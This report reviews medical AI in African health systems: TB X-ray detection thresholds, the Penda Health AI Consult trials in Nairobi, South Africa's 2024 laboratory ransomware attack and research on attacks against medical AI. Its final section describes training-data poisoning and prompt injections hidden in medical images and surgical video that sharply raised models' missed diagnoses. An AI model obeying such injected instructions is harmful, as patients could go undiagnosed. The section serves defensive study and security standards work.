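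The lower threshold finds ten more people with tuberculosis but requires 1,495 more tests, or about 150 for each extra case. A district with enough tests might accept that, since an untreated patient can die or infect others.

If the district has only 2,600 tests, it would find fewer cases with the lower threshold. Staff who test flagged people in order of arrival would reach 64% of them and find about 58 cases, compared with 80 at the higher threshold. The district would find more cases with the lower threshold only if it could run more than 3,600 tests. Staff could also test the people with the highest scores first, but that amounts to raising the threshold.

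Qin and colleagues modelled a similar shortage, with enough tests for only 10% of the people screened. The best product still found 75.2% of cases. The threshold that selected 10% of people for testing ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, depending on the product.

The table is based on the assumption that the sputum test is always right, but the test misses some cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* followed 483 South Africans who lived with someone who had drug-resistant TB. At the start, 23 of them had TB, but a single routine sputum sample found only 7. Among people with a high score and a negative routine sample, more than 30% were later found to have TB, through more intensive testing or during follow-up. Some apparent false alarms are therefore real cases, so a clinic that can afford it should call back people with high scores.

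### The PROSPECT trial in Malawi

Accuracy studies don't show whether patients get treated sooner. *Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough* (MacPherson, Webb and colleagues, 2021) reports on PROSPECT, a randomised trial that tested this at a primary health centre in Blantyre, Malawi. The researchers assigned 1,462 adults with a cough to usual care, HIV testing, or HIV testing plus a chest X-ray. CAD4TB scored each X-ray, and people with a score of 45 or more had an Xpert test on site.

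| Result by day 56 | Usual care | HIV testing | HIV testing and X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 473 | 492 | 497 |
| Started TB treatment | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Median days to treatment | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Started on the first day | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Confirmed TB still undiagnosed or untreated | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Extra cost per person | – | $3.58 | $19.92 |

People in the X-ray group started TB treatment at almost three times the rate of those in usual care (hazard ratio 2.86). The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.04 to 7.87, so the true effect could be very small or very large. The researchers had expected 17% of patients to start TB treatment, but at most 3% did.

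The trial also tested more than the software. Research staff arranged the X-ray and the sputum test, and a radiologist read the images remotely and called people back if an image looked abnormal. The trial had no comparison group in which every coughing patient got a sputum test without an X-ray, which would have shown what the software added. Screening with X-rays first reduced the number of sputum tests only modestly, because 68% of the people X-rayed scored above the threshold.

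The researchers measured benefit in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health. If each of these years is valued at $1,200, about three times Malawi's annual income per person, HIV testing alone had an 83.9% chance of being cost-effective, and the package with X-rays had no chance. The extra cost works out to roughly $1,000 for each additional person who started TB treatment, but this estimate is very uncertain because there were so few patients.

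However, the analysis covered only 56 days. Treatment that prevents a death from TB may add decades of life, and the analysis left out almost all of that benefit. The trial is therefore good evidence that the package speeds up treatment, but weak evidence on whether it is worth the money.

Later research has not settled the question. *Enhanced tuberculosis screening using computer‐aided X‐ray diagnosis* (Burke, Nyirenda and colleagues, 2022) describes CASTLE, a trial that aimed to reduce deaths among hospital patients with HIV in Malawi. The trial combined X-ray software with a sensitive urine test, so it could not isolate the software's effect either. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a 2026 review, finds that evidence on cure and survival is still limited. It reports that economic studies are most favourable where many people have TB without symptoms and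 each machine screens many people.

### Calibrating the software locally

In 2021, WHO and a UN-backed research programme on tropical diseases published a toolkit for screening programmes, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*. Chen and colleagues set out a similar process. A programme first decides whom it will screen, how many missed cases it can tolerate and how many sputum tests it can run. It fixes the software version and tries it on a representative group, using its own X-ray machines. It then chooses a threshold and checks the results for groups such as women and people with HIV.

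It is hard to find out who has TB among the people the software clears. Chen and colleagues recommend testing all of them or a random sample. In the example above, the software clears 5,950 people at the lower threshold, 10 of whom have TB. A random tenth of them, 595 people, would include one case on average and would have about a 35% chance of including none. One clinic can't measure its missed cases this way at a reasonable cost, so a national TB programme would have to pool samples from many clinics.

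A cheaper method is to set the threshold according to how many people it refers for tests. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes a project in Manila that set CAD4TB's threshold at 25, to match the 35% of people whom radiologists had been referring. Two weeks later referrals had reached 37.5%, so the team raised the threshold to 28, and after eight months to 32. Referrals then fell below 25%, and the share of people screened who tested positive fell from 4.9% to 4.2%.

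This kept the work manageable and helped find 633 cases among 14,739 people. But the project sent only people with high scores for tests, so its results could not show whether the drop from 4.9% to 4.2% came from missed cases or from less TB in the neighbourhoods it visited later.

More elaborate thresholds may not be worth the trouble at first. In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) tried separate thresholds by age and sex in Uganda. According to Chen and colleagues, sensitivity rose only from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity. One well-chosen local threshold would be easier for staff to apply and for a regulator to check.

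### Working offline, and coping with updates

In PROSPECT, CAD4TB ran on a dedicated computer at the clinic, so it could score X-rays without a distant server. This setup suits places with poor connections and prevents the manufacturer from suddenly changing the software, but security fixes and performance records have to wait for a connection or a technician's visit.

Clinics that still use film can also photograph their X-rays with a phone and run the photographs through the software. Codlin and colleagues tested this by printing 1,466 digital X-rays from Vietnam on film, photographing them with a phone and running both versions through Genki. At 91.4% sensitivity, specificity was 89.3% for the digital files and 81.1% for the photographs. They took the photographs in ideal conditions, with a darkened room, a light box and a tripod. Only 58 people in the sample had TB, and nobody with a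 normal X-ray had a sputum test, which may have made the software look more accurate than it is. A clinic would need to test the software with its own phones and films before relying on the result.

Clinics that update their X-ray software may also need to change the threshold they use. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology* (2025) found that at 90% sensitivity, version 7 had a specificity of 65%, against 54% for version 6. The two versions needed notably different thresholds, so a clinic that installed version 7 but kept its version 6 threshold would not have got the measured improvement.

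Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) examined a similar problem in Ho Chi Minh City in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*. Chen and colleagues report that the median score rose from 0.35 with the older version to 0.61 with the newer one. With the old threshold, specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%, which would raise false alarms from about 5,370 to 7,610 in a district with 9,900 people without TB. With a new threshold, the newer version again found 90% of cases but was not significantly more specific than the old one.

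Chen and colleagues recommend running a new version alongside the old one on the same X-rays before switching, and keeping the old one available in case of trouble. For clinics with little money, they suggest a log of software versions, a count of referrals, occasional tests on people the software clears, and agreed triggers for calling in help. The referral count would have revealed the INSIGHT CXR problem within days. The count is less reliable when an update lowers scores, because staff may welcome the lighter workload without realising that they are missing cases.

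### What a buyer can learn before purchase

Worodria and colleagues found that accuracy varied by country and patient group. Tailoring thresholds to each population reduced the differences, except for people with HIV, people aged 50 and over, and former TB patients. Buyers need to know about any weakness that a new threshold cannot fix before they sign a contract. A standard can require makers to report results for each of these groups, as WHO's draft specification does for the important ones. A health ministry could then plan another route to diagnosis for former TB patients, such as comparing the new X-ray with an old one.

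Independent tests on African images would also expose weak products. In Qin and colleagues' comparison, with specificity near 70%, INSIGHT CXR detected 89.5% of cases and RADIFY detected 43.4%. RADIFY and one of the two most accurate products, Nexus CXR, both come from South African suppliers, so a local supplier is no substitute for a local test. A standard could also require suppliers to disclose how an update changes the scores.

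At the Blantyre health centre, 68% of coughing patients scored above 45, and 26 of those 305 people did not complete a sputum test. A clinic can learn such figures only by using the software and keeping records, not from a certificate. Cases the software misses are harder to trace, because these patients go home with a reassuring result and may be diagnosed months later at another hospital. A TB programme could find some of them by checking its register of new patients against the list of people the software cleared.

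## A language-model assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

AI Consult gives clinicians written advice on almost any complaint a patient brings, whereas an X-ray reader produces a score that a laboratory test can later confirm or contradict. The tool runs on GPT-4o, a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text how to generate more) made by the American company OpenAI. Clinicians use it at Penda Health, a private network of 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi that together see more than 1,000 patients a day. In two large studies in 2025, the records of clinicians with the tool contained fewer errors, but neither study showed that their patients recovered better.

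### From typed note to red alert

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship rather than a medical degree. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe what happens as the officer types up a visit:

1. The officer fills in a field, such as the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines, and clicks elsewhere. The software then sends GPT-4o everything entered so far, without the patient's name or other identifiers.
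2. Standing instructions go with the record. They describe Penda's clinics, summarise treatment guidelines and give examples of problems that deserve each level of alert.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer may open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before going on.
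5. The officer decides what to do. If the officer changes the entry, the model checks it again.

In one example, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer says the tool helped her find an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed.

The line between yellow and red works like the X-ray reader's decision threshold, but nobody can set it by choosing a number, so Penda moved it by rewriting the instructions. Early versions raised red alerts for too many gaps in patients' histories. Clinicians who see too many alerts start to ignore them, so Penda relaxed the rule. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, still triggered a red alert.

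### Fewer errors in the records

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The software ran silently for the other half and logged the alerts they would have seen. The study had 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without. Its stated total is 39,849 visits, but the visits in the two groups add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated a random sample of 5,666 records. They did not know which clinicians had the tool, or that it existed. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The main results cover visits from 1 March onward, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool.

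| Type of error | Relative reduction with the tool (95% confidence interval) | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% (21.9–40.5%) | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% (1.0–18.8%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9–24.2%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8–18.3%) | 14 |

By these figures, the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and just under 50% with it, and a diagnostic error in about 35% and 29%. These high rates may reflect strict rating as well as poor care. The physicians also often disagreed about whether a treatment contained an error. Agreement between pairs of them was only 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But this is unlikely to explain the lower error rates with the tool, because random disagreement tends to hide differences between groups.

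A bigger problem is that the physicians rating the care saw only the written record. AI Consult reads the same record and prompts clinicians to fill its gaps, and by the end of the study clinicians with the tool were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. If a clinician listens to a child's chest but doesn't write it down, the tool can remove that "error" without changing the child's care. Korom and colleagues raise a similar concern about the AI models they also used as raters, but it applies to the physicians too. The problem is most serious for history-taking, where the reduction in errors was largest, and is a weaker explanation for the drop in wrong prescriptions.

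The study tested the software combined with coaching from colleagues and feedback from Penda, which showed each clinician with the tool how often they left a red alert unresolved compared with their peers. Before the coaching and feedback began, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with the tool, a difference that could easily have been chance. By the end, 20% of visits with the tool finished with an unresolved red alert, compared with 40% of visits where the alerts stayed hidden. A clinic that installs the software without the coaching should expect a smaller benefit.

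Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Visits in the AI group took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven in the AI group and five in the other. In three cases from each group, the tool's advice might have prevented or reduced harm if the clinician had seen and followed it. Two of these six patients died. One was a young adult with chest pain, for whom the tool generated red alerts that the clinician, who did not have access to it, never saw. The other was an infant with low oxygen, treated early in the roll-out when red alerts did not display reliably. In three more cases the tool did not flag the problem, which in one case was a medicine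 that is unsafe in early pregnancy. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice created a new danger.

OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse and report it, and selected the physician raters. All but one of the 18 authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. The raters didn't know which group they were scoring, which limits how far these ties could have affected the scores, but the ties could still have affected which results the authors emphasised. The abstract reports the fall in errors and the clinicians' praise but not the patients' outcomes.

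### The randomised trial

A more independent trial followed almost immediately, running in all 16 clinics from 22 April to 16 July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. However, two authors hold stock options in Penda.

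The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. They phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit and lost touch with fewer than 1%. Kenyan family physicians who did not know which group each patient was in then judged whether treatment had failed. Failure meant the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

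Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes 1, which would mean no effect. The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, accounted for 23% of the patients in one group and 9% in the other. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to one more.

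The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Its result therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

The records again improved with the tool. The odds that a visit had an appropriate diagnosis on file were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But the researchers found no significant differences in the particular decisions they checked, such as antibiotics for fever, malaria medicines and the treatment of high blood pressure. Some of the patient groups were small, and Penda's regular audits may have left less to improve than elsewhere. Even so, the pattern fits the suspicion that the tool improves records more than it improves care. The tool is cheap, at about four US cents per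 patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

### When the advice is wrong

In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 4.2% of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The rate was higher for an earlier version of the tool, which gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), most often an unsuitable medicine. Clinicians at least partly followed 67 of the 115. The model made some errors because it was unfamiliar with local conditions. It read "FGC", short for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision, and it flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal although Nairobi lies about 1,800 metres above sea level.

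Penda's own audit of 100 cases with the same version had found no unsafe advice. If the true rate were 7.8%, a random sample of 100 cases would have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of containing no unsafe advice, so the two teams almost certainly used different criteria. A second look at the 37 most serious cases suggests that the later reviewers were strict. Many were judgement calls, and in most of them the model had endorsed or overlooked a mistake already in the clinician's notes. That makes the 67 cases somewhat less alarming, since some of those clinicians may have kept to their original plan, although the model still gives false reassurance when it endorses a mistake.

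### African questions and African languages

Such models do better on written questions, at least in English, though the results from *AfriMed-QA* (2024), an early test, were less encouraging. *AfriMed-QA* has about 15,000 English-language questions from more than 60 medical schools in 16 African countries. The 30 models tested did clearly worse on its multiple-choice questions than on those from the American medical licensing exam, so asking questions in English does not guarantee that a model can handle African medicine.

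Newer models do well on Kenyan cases. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2025 on 507 cases written by Kenyan nurses. On a five-point scale for following medical guidelines, the models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72, while Kenyan doctors averaged 2.86. The doctors wrote their answers by hand in 10 to 15 minutes, and more than half of them had less than a year's experience. The models also received each case already written up, whereas a clinician has to get the information by questioning the patient. The Penda trial shows that such a lead may change little for patients.

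Models are generally weaker in African languages. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models on medical questions in 12 languages. The best model averaged 77% across the 12 languages, but nearly every model did markedly worse in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu than in the questions' original language. Outside medicine, the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) finds the best results in Swahili, which has the most training data, and some of the weakest in Wolof.

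Model size can matter more than language. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models about malaria, sickle cell disease and TB in English and Hausa. Two Hausa speakers scored each answer from 2 (correct) to −1 (harmful), using Nigerian treatment guidelines.

| Models | Average in English | Average in Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Five small models that run on an ordinary computer | 1.57 | −0.03 |
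| One large model, reached over the internet | 2.00 | 1.75 |

One of the small models answered many of the Hausa questions in Swahili, and the two with extra medical training did no better than the rest. The test produced only 128 answers, so only the broad gap is reliable. That gap is a serious problem for a clinic in northern Nigeria with a poor internet connection. TB software can run offline on a computer in the clinic, as CAD4TB did in Malawi, but a language model small enough to do the same may give dangerous advice in Hausa, and the large one is unavailable whenever the network fails.

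### Why standards for fixed software fit badly

Reviewers have to judge whether advice on a whole visit was right, because no laboratory test can settle it as a sputum test can for TB software. The Penda studies show that reviewers disagree about what counts as an error or as harm. The same input can also produce different advice. Penda reduced this variation by fixing the instructions and using a setting that makes the model's wording more predictable, but the answers may still differ.

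The colours are easier to test than the advice. In the 2025 study, physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the tool's last alert on treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. The colours therefore track treatment errors, but a green alert doesn't show that treatment is safe. A standard could require testing on a fixed set of Kenyan cases with mistakes that a panel had agreed on in advance, and the Kenyan nurses' cases would be a good starting point. A tester would run each case several times and measure how many serious mistakes triggered a red alert and how many sound visits wrongly triggered one, which would give the alert's sensitivity and specificity.

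Such a test would need repeating, because the tool keeps changing. Penda designed AI Consult to work with any language model and can also change the tool's behaviour by editing its instructions. OpenAI decides when to release new versions of GPT-4o and withdraw old ones. The trial's report names the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but enrolment began in April, so either the model changed during the trial or the label is imprecise. A change control plan like the one WHO recommends for TB software could cover Penda's edits, but it would work for the model only if OpenAI gave notice of changes and kept the old version available during testing.

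### WHO's guidance and Kenya's rules

In January 2024 WHO published guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in and produce several kinds of data, such as text and images. GPT-4o is one of them. WHO asks governments to assign a regulator to assess and approve such models for use in health care, as far as resources permit. It also recommends compulsory independent audits, after release, of models used on a large scale, with published results broken down by user group. The guidance is not legally binding and sets no maximum error rate. Agweyu and colleagues cite WHO's advice to evaluate AI locally, in real conditions, before using it at scale, which Penda's studies do better than most.

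Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, according to Agweyu and colleagues, so the trial went ahead without device approval. It still needed clearance from an ethics committee, the national research commission and two county governments, and the 2025 study also had approval from the Ministry of Health and the Digital Health Agency. These bodies were approving research, so their decisions do not license routine use. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 governs how Penda handles patients' information, but it does not cover whether AI Consult's advice is medically sound.

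The board's decision concerned one product that advises a clinician, and it may not apply to a chatbot that advises patients directly. For tools like AI Consult, the decision leaves most of the responsibility with the licensed clinician and the clinic's owner, so no device rule requires the owner to keep checking the tool or to report its failures outside the clinic. In *Integrating artificial intelligence into African health systems and emergency response*, Ndembi, Rammer and colleagues (2025) propose a nine-step framework that would fill part of this gap. It includes tests on local data, regulatory approval and continuous monitoring. Several of them work for the African Union's public health agency, but the framework is a journal proposal and is not binding.

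### Penda's safeguards and what a standard could add

Penda put several safeguards in place without any rule requiring them. A standard could turn them into duties and correct their weaknesses.

| Penda's safeguard | What the studies found | What a standard could require |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician makes every decision | Clinicians at least partly followed 67 of 115 harmful recommendations in 2024 | A test of whether staff notice and reject wrong advice |
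| Staged roll-out, with silent running for half the clinicians | It exposed slow responses and ignored alerts | A silent run before every change of model or major change to the instructions |
| Staff report safety problems | 12 reports in a study of almost 40,000 visits | Regular outside review of a random sample of visits, including those with green ticks |

Clinician control is the weakest of the three as a defence against bad advice, and it also lets clinicians disregard good advice. In the trial, clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the red alerts under review, although the experts considered most of those alerts sound. Forcing clinicians to obey would be worse, because about one alert in 24 was unsafe or inappropriate. A standard would do better to require the clinic to measure how often clinicians follow bad advice and how often they fail to follow good advice.

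*From model failure to system harm* uses the Penda studies to argue for monitoring the model's output, the clinician's response and the patient's outcome separately. This makes sense because the three can diverge. Most harmful advice in the 2024 audit led to changes or decisions in the record, yet follow-up found no injured patients. Monitoring all three is expensive, and few public clinics can match Penda's resources, which included its own quality team, a digital record system and outside researchers. A county health department could share the work by reviewing a few hundred visits a year across all its clinics and logging which model and instructions each clinic used.

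## The 2024 ransomware attack on South Africa's public laboratories, and attacks on medical AI

In June 2024, criminals attacked South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service (NHLS), which does about 400,000 tests a day, and cut off most of the country's public hospitals and clinics from their laboratory results. The target was not an AI system, and the official accounts do not mention AI, but medical AI depends on networks like this one. People flagged by TB software still need a laboratory test, and AI Consult can give feedback only on results that reach the patient's record. Researchers have shown that attackers can also make the models themselves produce wrong outputs.

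### Six weeks without a network

According to *Cyber hack attack* (Ellis, 2025), the attackers, an extortion group called BlackSuit, got in on 21 June after an employee clicked a link in a fraudulent email. Early the next morning, their ransomware began encrypting files so that the NHLS could no longer read them. Ransomware groups demand money for the key, but the NHLS refused to pay.

The laboratory machines still worked, but staff had no email, internet or access to TrakCare, the system doctors use to order tests and see results. They also lost access to an archive holding decades of results. Mzekandaba (2025) reports in *2024 hack aftermath hits national lab's annual targets* that the NHLS found parts of its systems were missing, including on its backup server.

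Laboratories cut back to urgent tests. Staff entered samples by hand, printed the results and passed them on by paper, phone or WhatsApp. In emergencies, some wrote results on their hands and ran upstairs to the doctors. Most tests took about twice as long as usual. A full blood count for a hospital patient, which should take under two hours, took four. Many of the less urgent tests took far longer. Mlisana, the NHLS's chief executive, said that hardly anything came through in July. Nobody has yet established how many patients were harmed.

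Official forecasts of the recovery were too optimistic. The NHLS first expected to be fully operational by 15 July, but only some critical services were back by 1 August, according to The Citizen's *NHLS restores some critical infrastructure months after cyberattack* (2024). Later that month, South Africa's Department of Health announced in *Deputy Minister Joe Phaahla on NHLS efforts to restore operations after cyber-attack* that operations were "fully restored". Yet in October the NHLS was still decrypting old data, and in March 2025 Mlisana told Parliament that test volumes had only just returned to normal, nine months after the attack. The August announcement may have meant only that the main systems were running again, not that doctors could retrieve patients' earlier results.

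### What the attackers took

It is still unclear what data the attackers copied. Four days after the attack, the NHLS cited a preliminary investigation and said that "all patient data is safe" (SAnews, *National Health Laboratory Service hit by cyber attack*, 2024). Comparitech reported that in July BlackSuit claimed to have stolen 1.2 terabytes of data, including medical and employee data. An extortion group has a strong incentive to exaggerate, but the NHLS had also had very little time to rule out a theft when it made its statement.

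The later evidence is mixed. Daily Maverick (2025) reports that the attackers did not reach the separate server that held patient information. It also reports that the NHLS apparently labels tests with a number and links them to patients later, which would make stolen results harder to trace to a person. But in August 2025 the NHLS's chief information officer, Sylvia Sathekge, said the organisation was still working out how far the attack had affected the people whose data it held.

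South Africa's Information Regulator, which enforces the data protection law, asked the NHLS what safeguards it had in place and, in March 2025, was considering a full investigation. The regulator's record suggests that a fine is unlikely to drive security spending. In 2023, it fined the Department of Justice R5 million for ignoring an order to renew its security software after an earlier ransomware attack. By comparison, the NHLS's repairs have cost about R300 million so far, more than half of it for network equipment and firewalls.

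### Old systems and an incomplete plan

The NHLS told Parliament that most of its equipment was out of date and that it could not install security fixes. Staff knew too little about fraudulent emails, and the executive lacked technology skills. The NHLS introduced two-step verification, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, only after the attack. It had a written procedure for working without TrakCare, but the procedure did not cover a cyberattack that disabled all its other systems too.

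The effects of the attack outlasted the outage. The NHLS missed a quarter of its annual targets because of the attack, according to Sathekge. Medical Brief reports that delays from the attack also contributed to an audit disclaimer for 2024/25, meaning the auditors could not give an opinion on the accounts. In March 2026, the Parliament of South Africa (2026) called the NHLS to explain how it would prevent further system downtime, though the notice does not give a cause for the latest disruptions.

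An outage like this can make an accurate AI system almost useless. The district in the earlier example screens 10,000 people for TB and sends 4,050 of them for a sputum test. If it spreads this work over a year and gets no results for 40 days, about 440 flagged people will be waiting, and about ten of them will have TB, even if the X-ray software runs perfectly on a laptop throughout. A country also needs its archive of past results to test AI on its own patients.

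### Poisoned training data

Attacks on the model itself are less visible because the system keeps running and gives confident answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises an experiment on poisoning the training data of medical language models, published by Alber, Yang and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. The researchers replaced 0.001% of the training data, or about one word in 100,000, with medical misinformation. Harmful answers to their test questions rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests did not change.

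The unchanged scores are the more worrying result because a regulator that checked such a model only with standard tests would have no reason to reject it. An attacker would need to get false text into the training data, but much of that data comes from public web pages, and the review describes the method as cheap and technically simple. The experiment was a simulation, so it does not show how often anyone has done this to a model in use.

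The researchers also tested a defence that compares a model's medical statements with a database of established facts, such as which drugs treat which diseases. It caught 91.9% of harmful passages, but about one in five of its warnings was false. In ordinary use, where harmful answers should be rarer, a larger share of the warnings would be false. The database also has to match local medical guidelines, because one built from American guidelines might flag correct Kenyan advice.

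A hospital is more likely to face this problem when someone adapts an existing model using a small collection of local records or guidelines, a step called fine-tuning. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, a 2025 study, found that both open and commercial models were vulnerable at this stage. A team adapting a model to Hausa, for example, should know who wrote each document it uses and keep a copy of the collection that nobody can change without being noticed.

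### Hidden instructions in medical images

Attackers can also alter a model's input instead of the model itself. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) made 594 attempts to mislead four models that interpret both images and text. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, including scans, photographs of skin and microscope slides. Some attacks put a false instruction in the accompanying text, and others put it in an image, sometimes in lettering that a person would easily overlook.

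| Model | Cancers missed normally | Cancers missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Even without an attack, none of these models was fit to read scans on its own. The sample was small, and every patient had cancer, so the study could not show whether an attack would make the models report cancer in healthy people. But the increases are too large to dismiss, and the attackers needed no access to the models' internals, unlike those in Gabriel and Yusuf's X-ray experiment.

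The researchers tried telling the model to behave ethically, having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer, and doing both. None of these defences worked for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 64.8% to 27.8%.

AI Consult runs on GPT-4o, the model with the largest increase. It is less exposed than the table suggests, because Penda's clinicians type the record themselves and an outsider has few ways to add text to it. Its exposure would increase if it began to read referral letters or scans from other hospitals. Clusmann and colleagues recommend that experts check important decisions. This helps, but Penda's clinicians often followed harmful advice even when nobody was trying to deceive them.

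Newer models have done better, but not well enough. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 clips of surgical video, with tasks such as spotting bleeding or a forgotten needle. When false text stayed on screen throughout, accuracy fell from 74% to 22% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 80% to 50% for its successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose answers sometimes included a warning that the text did not match the video. Accuracy fell from 65% to 24% for o4-mini-high and from 70% to 16% for Qwen 2.5-VL.

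The attacks worked in both directions, making models miss real bleeding and report bleeding that was not there. Asking the models to reason step by step was not a reliable defence either. On the bleeding clips, it raised Qwen's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. All these models are at least a year old, and it is unclear how the leading models of late 2026 would perform. The improvement between the two Gemini versions is a reason to retest after each update.

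### What the security standards require

IEC 81001-5-1, published in 2021, is the main international standard on security for health software. It adds security work to the software life cycle defined in IEC 62304, and it covers laboratory and hospital software as well as medical devices. It does not set a minimum level of security for the finished product.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) covers similar ground in guidance that regulators can adopt. Its main document, from 2020, also gives hospitals a share of the work, and two documents from 2023 deal with component lists and with old devices. Four demands in the standard and the guidance matter most here:

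- **Threat modelling:** the maker maps how data enter and leave the product, works out who could tamper with them at each point, and designs and tests protections.
- **Updates:** the maker watches for new weaknesses, tells customers about them and supplies tested fixes in good time. The IMDRF also wants makers to announce early when support will end, so that hospitals can replace or isolate the product.
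- **Component lists:** the maker records the outside software in its product, with version numbers. When someone finds a flaw in one component, a hospital can look up which of its machines contain it.
- **Incident response:** the maker has a way to receive reports of weaknesses and act on them, and the hospital has a plan for working through an attack and recovering.

For the NHLS, updates and incident response would have mattered most. A supplier's fix does not help if the customer's equipment is too old to install it. Threat modelling by TrakCare's maker might have made the laboratory system harder to disable, but it would not have stopped an employee from clicking on a link in an email. IEC 81001-5-1 therefore covers only part of the problem. The IMDRF's advice to hospitals on access, updates and training fits better but is not binding by itself, whereas South Africa's banks have compulsory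 cybersecurity rules.

A conventional component list might name the language model and its version, but it would not show which documents the model was trained on. To cover poisoned training data, the maker would have to extend the list to its data, as ETSI's AI security standard does by requiring records of data sources. An update is also harder to supply, because no small patch removes false information from a model. The maker has to retrain the model, return to an earlier version or filter its answers.

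Threat modelling is the most useful of the four against hidden instructions, provided that the maker treats every image and document as something an attacker may have written. The European draft on AI cybersecurity explicitly names this attack and data poisoning, which is an advantage over standards written for ordinary software. But no working defence against hidden instructions exists yet, so hospitals have to rely more on incident response. A hospital would need to switch the model off quickly, keep the original inputs and trace every patient whose images the model had read since the attack began.

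### Faster attacks on old weaknesses

AI has since made it easier to attack neglected networks. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) says that on 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks carried out with AI. Attackers combine software meant for authorised security tests with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency stressed that none of the weaknesses they exploit is new. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) adds that the agency believes ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

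That is encouraging for a hospital that follows good practice, but the NHLS did not in 2024. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, a description that would also fit the laboratories' unpatched computers. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update because AI also helps defenders find them. This puts a hospital that cannot install the fixes at greater risk, because each published fix can show attackers where to look.

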